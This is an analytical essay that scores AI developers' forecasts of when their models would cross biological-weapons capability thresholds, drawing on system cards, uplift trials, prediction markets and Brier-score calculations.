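In the April 2024 interview where he gave his range for ASL-4, Amodei said that ASL-3 "could easily happen this year or next year" (*KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*), a window of about 20 months. "Could easily" is stronger than the "could" he used for ASL-4, but he gave no probability for either.

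By November he thought 2025 was the more likely year. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Anthropic was already preparing its ASL-3 safeguards and expected to have them ready "quite soon". He also said it was "dangerous to cry wolf", because people will stop listening if they hear that a model is risky and then see that it is harmless. That worry gives a company a reason not to declare a threshold met too early.

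The most specific warning came on 24 February 2025, in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. The company judged that the new model was far enough below the novice threshold not to need stronger safeguards, but saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". No other novice-tier warning came as close to giving a probability, though "substantial" could mean 20 per cent or 70.

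Anthropic based the warning on recent tests. In its main trials, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its safeguards removed. Outside participants scored an average of 24 per cent without the model and 50 per cent with it, and Anthropic employees scored 27 and 57 per cent. Scores were about 2.1 times as high with the model. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to 2.8 times, and thought that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Nobody in either group produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

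Other results were closer to Anthropic's thresholds. On a long set of virology tasks, the model scored 69.7 per cent. Anthropic would have ruled out the capability below 50 per cent and accepted that the model had it above 80 per cent. The model beat specialists on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27.

However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the planning trials, on the weapons questions and on a separate virology test. Anyone extrapolating from those scores would not have expected the next model to need new safeguards. Anthropic must have given more weight to something else, such as its experts' impressions or the general pace of progress. The company had tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of them during training, so it may also have had early results from the next model,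 though it doesn't say so.

Two weeks later, at the CFR event, Amodei said that Anthropic might reach ASL-3 that year. The remark adds little, since he referred to the card himself, saying of the last model that "this model isn't ASL-3 yet but it's getting there".

### A precautionary activation

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 before it had determined whether the model needed that level of protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on important tests, and that some outside testers found it "qualitatively differently" capable from anything they had tried before. Because of these results, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though they did not show that it had. Kaplan told TIME, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

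After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on whichever model next became its most advanced, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them working before it needed them and to start improving them through use. From then on, their activation depended more on when Anthropic released that model than on how it scored.

Even without this decision, Anthropic would probably have applied the higher standard, because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold and its policy at the time required that standard in cases of doubt. The test results therefore support the February warning, though less strongly than a confirmed crossing would, because they show only that Opus 4 came close enough to the threshold for Anthropic to be unsure.

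Anthropic's February warning about "our next model" was also true of only one of its next two models. Claude Sonnet 4 came out on the same day as Opus 4 and, in Anthropic's view, did not approach the novice threshold. Readers in February could not have known which model the phrase referred to.

Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to the lower standard, ASL-2, if further tests cleared the model. But nine months later, in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its models under ASL-3 "potentially do meet" the novice threshold, with "high uncertainty". *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessments, describes the threshold as "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic did not state plainly that a model had the capability until it released Mythos 5.1 in September, 467 days after it activated ASL-3.

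Whether Amodei's window of 2024 to 2025 looks accurate therefore depends on which event is used to judge it. Anthropic adopted the safeguards about two-thirds of the way through the window. Its first clear finding of the capability came eight months after the window closed, and by then the threshold no longer covered nuclear or radiological weapons. A model may well have had the capability in 2025 without Anthropic being able to tell.

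His own statements are ambiguous about which event he meant. In March 2025, months after Anthropic had begun using the term "ASL" only for safeguards, he still described "an ASL-3 model" as one that could let an unskilled person do what would otherwise take a PhD in virology.

### OpenAI's two warnings before High

OpenAI published its first clear warning about novices on 25 February 2025, a day after Anthropic's. Its *Deep research system card* assessed a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports. The card rated the tool Medium for chemical and biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. But several tests indicated that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices reproduce one, which would warrant a High rating. OpenAI expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future" if capability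 kept rising at the same pace.

Deep research ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in full that spring, so the company was already working with its next major model when it made the forecast. o3 stayed below High. The warning named no model, so this result does not contradict it, but it shows that "on the cusp" can describe several releases in a row.

On 18 June OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach High. Heidecke was slightly more specific in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, saying he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to do so. The company gave no date, which makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong, because OpenAI could always say that a later successor would reach High.

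OpenAI probably also knew a good deal about its next release. It wrote in June that it ran its tests during training to get "early and regular snapshots" of what a model could do. ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks with a web browser and other tools, came out 29 days later, so OpenAI had very likely begun testing it when it wrote this.

OpenAI's system card for that launch, *ChatGPT agent*, explains that the company chose to treat the model as High even though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that each recent improvement looked minor but that a series of them could carry a model over the threshold. A developer that waits for one large jump may never see one. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on weapons threats, also described the decision as precautionary.

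The mixed test results supported this. A version of the agent without the usual refusals did no better than earlier models on a test of virology troubleshooting. It did better than any of them on a test of fixing laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert's 42 per cent. SecureBio found it roughly as good as o3, except on tasks where searching many sources helped. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5.

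Seven outside specialists thought the agent could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months, so their assessments fell far short of showing that a novice could succeed.

With evidence like this, OpenAI could have treated o3 as High in April, about seven weeks after its February warning, when its models were already "on the cusp". It could also have waited for GPT-5 in August, more than five months after the warning. The actual interval of 142 days reflects OpenAI's tolerance for doubt as well as the progress of its models.

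### How long the warnings ran

The table counts the days from each warning to the company's first precautionary decision at the novice tier.

| Warning | Forecast | Main basis | Days to decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 12 April 2024 | ASL-3 "could easily happen this year or next year" | Scaling trend | 405 | Anthropic activated ASL-3 in the second year |
| Amodei, 11 November 2024 | No surprise if ASL-3 came in 2025; 2024 still possible | Not given | 192 | Anthropic activated it in 2025 |
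| Anthropic, 24 February 2025 | "Substantial probability" that the next model may require ASL-3 | Tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87 | Opus 4 got ASL-3; Sonnet 4 did not need it |
| Amodei, 10 March 2025 | ASL-3 possible in 2025 | The February assessment | 73 | Anthropic activated it in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 25 February 2025 | Models will cross High "in the near future" | Tests, including of an early o3 | 142 | o3 stayed below; OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High |
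| OpenAI, 18 June 2025 | Upcoming models will reach High | Probably tests during training | 29 | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High |

All six warnings in the table appear correct, but on the basis of only two decisions. Amodei and Anthropic made four of the warnings about the same activation, so those four count as one correct forecast.

The two decisions were not fully independent either. Both companies worked with SecureBio, whose virology test the large developers use, and their models were improving at about the same time. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 less than four weeks before OpenAI made its June forecast, so OpenAI's executives could see that a close competitor no longer felt it could rule out the same danger.

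The 2025 warnings were also partly reports of what staff had already seen. They were honest and useful, but a company could issue them without understanding what drives dangerous capabilities over several years.

The companies could also bring about the events they had forecast, and each judged the result itself. Anthropic warned that its next model might need ASL-3, then decided to apply ASL-3 whether or not the model needed it. It probably did not do this to make its forecast come true. Safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate customers, and Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic did not want to affect those customers. But because Anthropic had warned of ASL-3 and prepared for it, ASL-3 was cheaper to activate, which made the forecast more likely to come true.

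Amodei's forecast of April 2024 is less open to these objections. He made it more than a year ahead, extrapolating from a trend to models Anthropic had not yet built. It deserves more credit than the later warnings, but still not much. Amodei gave no probability, but if someone who understood the trend would have given ASL-3 an 80 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2025, and someone guessing would have given it 50 per cent, the activation favours the informed forecaster by only 1.6 to 1.

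### What carries over to the state-level tier

The success of the 2025 warnings is weak evidence about whether a model will reach the state-level tier by 2028, because those warnings were based on tests of existing models. Amodei had no such test results for ASL-4 in 2024, when Anthropic had not yet defined it.

His ASL-3 forecast is a better comparison because he made it moments before the ASL-4 range and by the same reasoning. It gives some reason to take the range seriously. Still, he was looking less than two years ahead for ASL-3 and nearly five for ASL-4, and the effect of an error in the assumed pace of progress grows with time. He could also describe ASL-3 fairly concretely. Developers can test whether a model helps novices by giving it to people without the relevant training and grading their plans, but they can't recruit a state weapons programme for a comparable test.

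The novice tier's definition was also more stable. In February 2025 OpenAI described High as meaningful help for novices making known biological threats, and it applied much the same standard in July, although it had revised its framework in between. Anthropic's state-level threshold has had three wordings, so a forecaster could predict the technology correctly and still be wrong about whether it would meet the threshold as reworded.

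The state-level tier will probably have a long period of doubt too. Anthropic took more than 15 months to go from being unable to rule out the novice capability to stating plainly that a model had it. It knows less about the state-level threat and has fewer people who can judge the results, so the doubt may last longer.

However, Anthropic now responds to doubt differently. Doubt was enough for it to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4, but not to treat Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-2. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that these judgements are biased towards "not crossed" because such capabilities are hard to measure. The bias is avoidable, since Anthropic's policy in 2025 pushed doubtful cases towards "crossed".

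If Anthropic had handled its doubts about Mythos 5 as it handled those about Opus 4, it might well have declared state-level protections necessary in 2026, near the middle of Amodei's forecast range.

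## Scoring the forecasts

Whether any model had reached the state-level tier by December 2026 depends on the rule used. No developer has said that one of its models has reached it. But when Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it conceded a good deal about what the model could do for well-resourced teams and restricted the public version's biology capabilities. Under looser rules, that already makes Amodei's forecast of 2025 to 2028 correct.

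### Three rules for deciding that a model has reached the tier

Under the determination rule, a model reaches the tier when its developer formally states that the model has crossed the state-level threshold as worded that day. This rule is the easiest to check, but a developer can delay the result by rewording the threshold.

The admission rule guards against that by requiring only that the developer admit a model may meet an earlier wording, or admit that it cannot rule this out.

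Under the safeguards rule, a model counts as reaching the tier when the developer deploys protections aimed at the danger the tier describes, whatever the developer concludes about the threshold.

The rules can give different answers because a company can act long before it declares anything. The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* explains why this is likely with biological weapons. A company needs evidence about nearly the whole path from design to use to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, but one missing or uncertain step is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Mowshowitz expects companies to act as if a threshold had been crossed when a model is obviously risky but technically below it, and to change a threshold that a model has technically crossed if the crossing seems harmless. Both habits would make a formal determination the last of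 the three events to occur.

Under the determination rule, no Anthropic or OpenAI model counts as having reached state-level weapons capability. Anthropic has placed every model it has assessed below its state-level threshold, and OpenAI has placed none at Critical in biology.

Anthropic probably satisfied the admission rule on 9 June 2026, but this is an inference, because it did not say that Mythos 5 met an earlier wording of the threshold. In the June system card, Anthropic denied only that the model met "the specific threshold in version 3.3" of its policy. Several experts who tested the model reported that it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant, and Anthropic conceded that it could help well-resourced teams. Together, these capabilities come close to meeting CBRN-4, although that threshold concerned state programmes.

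It may have done so again in August. The Next Web reports Anthropic's statement that its models may give "significant uplift to relevant threat actors" right after describing the change to the novel-weapons threshold, which suggests that the statement was about the upper tier. Webull's account suggested it was about the lower tier, so the June card is the safer basis for scoring.

Anthropic also met the safeguards rule in June, at least in part. The new biology classifiers on Fable 5 match what Anthropic plans for this tier in its current policy. But Mythos 5 had only ASL-3 security, while in 2025 the company had expected this tier to require protection against theft by states.

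The table applies the scoring rules to the three statements about the state-level tier that can be at least partly checked. OpenAI has no row because it made no forecast for the Critical level in biology.

| Forecast | Determination rule | Admission rule | Safeguards rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, April 2024: ASL-4 could come between 2025 and 2028 | Not yet; open until the end of 2028 | Probably correct, June 2026 | Correct for limits on use, June 2026; not yet for security against states |
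| Anthropic, November 2025: clearly ruling out CBRN-4 may soon be difficult or impossible | Not a fair test, since Anthropic warned of doubt and not of a crossing | Probably correct, within seven months | Correct for limits on use, within seven months |
| Anthropic, February 2026: the same warning | Not a fair test, for the same reason | Probably correct, about four months later | Correct for limits on use, about four months later |

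The two warnings score better than such vague forecasts should. "Soon" sets no deadline, so a judge who thinks seven months is too long to count as "soon" could mark the first warning wrong. In that warning's favour, Anthropic found it hard to rule out the tier in June, even though it had just made the threshold harder to reach in most respects.

The scores for the novice tier had split the same way a year earlier. Amodei's forecast of ASL-3 in 2024 or 2025 was correct under the admission and safeguards rules but wrong under the determination rule.

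Traders on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, ran into this problem. The market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* covered announcements made before the end of 2025. After Anthropic activated ASL-3, one participant proposed settling the question as yes. Another objected that Anthropic was specifically not claiming that Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model. An earlier copy of the site showed a 65 per cent chance, and whether that was a fairly good or a fairly bad forecast depends on which participant was right.

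### The 2025 to 2028 range in numbers

Amodei gave a range and used the word "could", so his forecast can't be scored without adding numbers. The calculation here uses two assumptions that are not his: an 80 per cent chance that a model reaches the tier between January 2025 and December 2028, and an even spread of that chance over the 48 months. The remaining 20 per cent covers arrival after 2028, or never.

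Eighty per cent seems a fair reading of a range given by someone pressed for a guess, but Amodei may have meant much less. His predictions about AI in general are also hard to translate into probabilities. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, finds that only some of Anthropic's and Amodei's statements seem to give very powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of more than 50 per cent.

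On these assumptions each month carries about 1.67 percentage points. By the start of December 2026, 23 months had passed, so the probability that had fallen due was

0.80 × 23 ÷ 48 = 0.38, or 38 per cent.

Suppose that no model has crossed, as the determination rule has it. The 38 per cent has gone. That leaves 42 points for the 25 months to come and 20 points for later or never, 62 in all. The chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is now

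(0.80 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 0.68, or 68 per cent.

Someone who believed the 80 per cent forecast in 2024 should now believe it somewhat less, but still think arrival by 2028 more likely than not. The expected timing changes more. In 2024, the forecast made arrival more likely than not by the end of June 2027. After 23 months without a crossing, that date has moved to the middle of June 2028. Another year without one would remove most of the margin by which the probability of arrival by 2028 still exceeds 50 per cent.

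The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

For the question "Will a model have reached the tier by December 2026?", the assumed forecast is 38 per cent. If the answer is no, the score is 0.38 squared, or about 0.14. If the answer is yes, the score is 0.62 squared, or about 0.38.

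The forecast therefore scores better if no model has reached the tier yet than if one has, because the question covers only arrival by December 2026. A forecast that spreads its probability up to the end of 2028 gives such an early arrival less than an even chance. If the admission rule is the right one, Amodei's range was correct but, spread evenly, a little slow. When the whole range ends, the 80 per cent forecast will score 0.04 if a model has reached the tier and a worse 0.64 if none has.

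The next table varies the 80 per cent and keeps the even spread.

| Assumed chance of arrival in 2025 to 2028 | Share due by December 2026 | Chance of arrival by end of 2028 if no crossing yet | Brier score if the answer is no | Brier score if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 12% | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 24% | 34% | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 38% | 68% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 46% | 91% | 0.21 | 0.30 |

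The score depends more on the probability assumed for "could" than on anything that has happened since. If the answer is no, scores range from 0.01 to 0.21, and the person who thought the idea unlikely gets the lowest. Nobody can judge Amodei's forecast on this basis without first deciding what he meant by "could".

The scores also depend on the assumption that the chance of arrival is spread evenly over the range. Amodei believed in exponential progress, so he may have thought the later years more likely. If the monthly chance rises steadily from zero at the start of 2025, with the total still 80 per cent, the chance of arrival by December 2026 is only 18 per cent. The forecast then scores 0.03 if the capability had not arrived by that date and 0.67 if it had. If it had not, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is still 76 per cent. If the monthly chance instead starts high and falls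 steadily to zero, the chance of arrival by December 2026 is 58 per cent. If the capability had not arrived by then, the chance that it arrives in the rest of the range is 52 per cent.

### What outsiders expected

Few outsiders have forecast this event, and most of their questions differ from it in ways that affect the answer.

The closest match is a question on Metaculus, a site where volunteers submit probabilities and dates. *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) names CBRN-4. Its estimate was 16 October 2027, well inside Amodei's range and about three and a half months after the halfway date implied in 2024 by the assumed 80 per cent. But only three people had contributed. Anthropic dropped CBRN-4 in February 2026, so read literally, the event can no longer occur, and someone will have to decide whether CB-2 counts in its place.

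A companion question, Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), asks about Anthropic's thresholds for AI research. Two forecasters expected the lower threshold in August 2027 and the higher one in February 2028. The forecast date for weapons capability falls between these, so the forecasters may have seen all three as products of the same general progress.

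Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* counted either route to ASL-4, so it could resolve on AI research alone. In a copy from December 2025, traders gave ASL-4 a 20 per cent chance before the first half of 2027 and a 52 per cent chance before the first half of 2029. If those labels refer to the start of each half-year, these are the chances of ASL-4 by the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. If they refer to the end of each half-year, the chances by those dates are 12 and 48 per cent.

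Comparing the market fairly with Amodei's range requires updating the range for 2025 as well. After a year with no crossing, the assumed 80 per cent chance of a crossing by the end of 2028 falls to 75 per cent, including a 25 per cent chance by the end of 2026. The traders were only slightly more sceptical than this about 2026, but much more sceptical about the next two years. If no model reaches the tier in 2026, they would score 0.04 for that year and the assumed forecast would score 0.06, a trivial difference.

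The prices are not very reliable. Traders gave ASL-4 a 50 per cent chance before the first half of 2028 and 48 per cent before the second half, but the probability for the later date can't be lower, because it includes everything that happens before the earlier one. In a busy market, someone would have corrected this quickly.

Only one outside forecast, for 2025, had a clear result. Traders in Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* put the chance of an announcement by the end of that year at 6 per cent. The rules required Anthropic to say so publicly, clearly and "without hedging", which is even stricter than the determination rule. Anthropic made no such announcement, so the forecast scores less than 0.01. The assumed version of Amodei's range gave a 20 per cent chance by then and scores 0.04. Both scores are good because both forecasts gave 2025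 a low probability.

*Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, from the forecasting service FutureSearch, gives a much higher probability, 78 per cent by 21 May 2027. The question covers any of Anthropic's next tiers, including hacking and AI research, so the 78 per cent is not a forecast about weapons specifically. Either a determination or the activation of equivalent safeguards would count. FutureSearch thinks the most likely trigger is the protections that Anthropic promised for its AI-research threshold, and considers a crossing of CB-2 possible but less likely.

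Even a careful question about safeguards can leave room for dispute. FutureSearch treats its question as still open, although the biology classifiers of June 2026 were arguably next-tier safeguards already. It warns that Anthropic, as a newly public company, might describe new protections as policy updates and never formally announce activating them.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's studies

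The largest outside survey, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, concerns a different outcome. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the study, which questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59 per cent had a background in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent held doctorates.

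The institute asked experts how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities. The initial median forecast was 0.3 per cent a year. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The 1.25 per cent forecast fell to 0.4 per cent with strong safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of customers and orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

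None of these questions covers whether a model could help a state programme, or what a developer would conclude about its own model. The influenza scenario belongs to the novice tier. An epidemic also requires someone to want one and succeed in causing it, so the state-level capability could arrive in 2027 with no epidemic in 2028. A year without an epidemic would do little to test the forecasts, because it is almost as likely if the risk is 1.5 per cent as if it is 0.3 per cent.

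Most of the study's participants did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030. The institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The participants' forecasts were too late by at least five years, whereas sceptics suspect Amodei's of being too early. That error is a reason for outside experts to be cautious about dismissing 2028 as implausibly early for the state-level tier.

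A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute supports the opposite conclusion. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in mid-2025 of how much AI models improve people's laboratory skills, and the institute asked forecasters to predict the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028, which suggests they had expected the models to help more.

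Together, the studies suggest that people have underestimated how soon models would pass written tests and may have overestimated how much passing them would help in a laboratory. The state-level tier depends on practical success as well as knowledge. A forecast based on scaling laws could therefore be right about test scores and still give too early a date for reaching the tier.

### How little one range can show

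The three checkable statements are in practice one dated forecast and one warning, both from Anthropic, because the company's two warnings use nearly the same words. All three statements also depend on what happened with a single model, Mythos 5.

The lack of a crossing so far does little to distinguish believers from sceptics. A forecast of 80 per cent for arrival within the range implied a 62 per cent chance of no crossing by December 2026, and a forecast of 20 per cent implied a 90 per cent chance, so the result favours the sceptic by about 1.5 to 1. The outcome at the end of 2028 will favour one side or the other by 4 to 1, which is stronger evidence but still well short of showing that either understood the subject.

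Telling skill from luck would take many more cases. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated events an 80 per cent chance, and that is the true chance. Observers who suspect the chance is only 50 per cent would need about 16 events, on average, before the results favoured the forecaster's figure by 20 to 1. With one forecast range every four years, that would take more than sixty years.

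A single outcome can still count heavily against a very confident forecaster. Anyone who gave a 95 per cent chance of a crossing by the end of 2025 would score 0.90 under all three rules. Amodei said only that ASL-4 "could" come within four years, which avoided that risk but also gave up most of the credit for a correct forecast.

Forecasting smaller questions would produce scorable cases faster. The LessWrong post proposes warning levels between the two tiers, based on things a company can measure, such as how long a task takes people with a model's help or how much human correction the model's work needs. The levels are meant for deciding when to add safeguards, but companies could also forecast these measurements before each release. OpenAI could do the same with the results of its tests for Critical.

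## How far developers' own judgements can test their forecasts

A company's determination can be wrong. If Anthropic announces at the end of 2028 that no Claude model has crossed its state-level threshold, Amodei's range will count as a miss under the determination rule, even if the capability has arrived without anyone declaring it. A company could also declare a crossing because a model did impressively on written tests, when it would be of little use in a laboratory.

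### Reasons to warn early and declare late

For a time Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was both a forecaster and a judge of the outcome. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), he and another company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, together made the final decision on whether a model was far enough below a threshold. If they chose to release it, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects some of the directors.

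Some critics regard warnings as advertising. A company that says its next model might help build weapons also implies that the model will be very powerful, and the claim is easy to make because the model doesn't exist yet. Warnings may also encourage regulation that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. In October 2025 David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* mentions publicity stunts presented as safety measures, although it calls OpenAI's 2023 framework a step forward. It also criticises the framework for dwelling on unlikely future dangers while current models get facts wrong and show social bias.

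Anthropic has denied trying to alarm people. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), it described a biological attack as a low-probability, high-impact danger and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk. The denial proves little. The costly blocks on Fable 5 are better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic could have had the publicity without them.

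Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive despite the cost. When it relaxed the blocks in August 2026, it said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, a claim that also promotes the access it plans to sell to vetted biologists. Even a sincere company can be wrong about when a capability will arrive.

The opposite charge is that companies avoid finding dangerous capabilities because a finding brings extra work and restrictions. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) wrote that one could argue developers have an incentive to "underreport or insufficiently test" biological capabilities. They suggested that outside testers might deserve more trust. Among the eight developers they examined, Anthropic had reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus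 4, and OpenAI had reported four for o3 and o4-mini. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said whether they had tested for biological risk.

A company will not find a capability that it does not look for. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, as saying that no US policy requires companies to look.

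Companies have nevertheless made some declarations that placed burdens on themselves. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and paused work that did not meet its new security requirements. Both OpenAI and Anthropic applied their novice-tier safeguards on the basis of doubt alone, and Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in doing so. But Astra's working attacks were hard to dismiss, whereas indirect evidence about biology leaves a company much more room to decide that a model falls below the threshold.

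Although a declaration would still harm its reputation, Anthropic probably has less reason to avoid one than it did in 2025, because it has since dropped its plan for this tier to require security against theft by states.

Both charges can be true, because declaring that a model has a dangerous capability burdens a company more than warning that one soon will. A company influenced by both incentives would forecast early and declare late. Its forecasts would look premature even if its models improved on schedule, so a missed date would be poor evidence that the company had misjudged the technology.

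Of the two charges, avoidance is somewhat better supported for the state-level tier. Anthropic reworded its threshold shortly before a close decision, and the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 could check only what Anthropic had published. Neither fact proves a motive, and a company may have honest reasons to conclude that a model falls short of the threshold.

### Why one missing step is enough

Developers' judgements could lean towards "not crossed" even if nobody had a stake in the answer, because doubt about one step in a weapons project is enough for a developer to conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold. A developer cannot ethically test the whole project, so some doubt about individual steps is almost certain to remain.

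Suppose a weapons project has ten independent steps, and testers are 90 per cent sure, for each one, that a model could help enough. They should be 35 per cent sure that it could help enough with all ten. "Not crossed" is the more likely answer, so an honest company could give it and still have about a one in three chance of being wrong.

A model with a 35 per cent chance of having the capability would clearly have failed the requirements in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but under the 2026 policy Anthropic can judge that the same model has not crossed the threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any important route to harm, and provide "strong evidence" that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to assume that someone might steal the model or get around its safeguards, and allow for improvements in the months after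 testing.

Some tests also make it hard to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Ho and Berg looked at a trial for Claude Opus 4 in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25 per cent, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score without the model, which would be 125 per cent. The published description did not say whether scores could exceed 100 per cent. If they could not, the trial could help rule out significant additional risk, but no score could reach the threshold.

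The proposed warning levels between the two tiers are meant to correct this imbalance. A company would commit in advance to acting when a measurement passed a stated level, perhaps with separate levels for knowledge and practical execution. Once a result passed a level, the company would have to justify doing nothing, whereas now it can cite missing evidence as a reason not to act.

For example, a company might promise to strengthen its safeguards once a model let teams plan a project ten times faster. By the graders' estimates, Mythos 5 would have met that condition in June 2026, without anyone having to decide whether it could replace a leading specialist.

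Choosing the levels is difficult. If the real obstacle to a weapon is production, a model could exceed every warning level for planning and still not be very dangerous. Repeated false alarms might then teach people to ignore the warnings, as Amodei worried. The proposal does not specify any levels, and a company could reword them as easily as a threshold. Warning levels would make the evidence easier to follow, but someone would still have to judge what it meant for a whole weapons project.

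### What written tests leave out

Test scores can make a model look more useful than it is. Ho and Berg argued that a low score on a biology test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. Most of the tests they examined consisted of questions with automatically graded answers. These provide little evidence about tacit skill, the practical know-how people learn by doing, or about whether someone could obtain a suitable laboratory without attracting attention.

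Ho and Berg did not think these gaps made the danger implausible. They noted that virologists do not seem to consider manual skill much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories.

Newer tests are closer to real work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) measures how well AI agents, models that can use tools and act on their own, handle practical tasks in molecular biology, including writing instructions for laboratory robots. The agents matched or exceeded experts, who put in 175 hours of work for the comparison, and the researchers checked one of the tasks in a real laboratory. But existing tests may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations that are part of everyday science, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. OpenAI published its own set of 100 tasks on raw experimental data in November 2026.

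The history of state programmes is another reason for caution. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, argued that the Soviet and Iraqi programmes achieved less than their resources would suggest because skills did not pass easily from one person or site to another, a problem made worse by secrecy and poor management. If she is right, a programme with a model that could supply all the published science would still have many of the same problems.

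An AI model might ease some of the obstacles that state weapons programmes have faced. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom did not know its overall purpose. In such a programme, a scientist may be unable to consult a colleague who has already solved the same problem. A model can answer at least some of those questions without the programme having to share its secrets with more people. This is speculation, but it is a reason to doubt that the history alone can establish how much AI would help.

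### Laboratory trials in 2026

The strongest evidence that written tests overstate practical help comes from Active Site's trial with novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

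The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on stand-in tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to work out which materials to request.

Four people with access to models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without them, or raising it 2.6-fold.

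The group with models did better in smaller ways. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks, and it had more members reach the step in question at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

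Gains on computer-based tasks can be much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. This is roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase; the study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The two studies used different tasks and people, so the comparison is rough.

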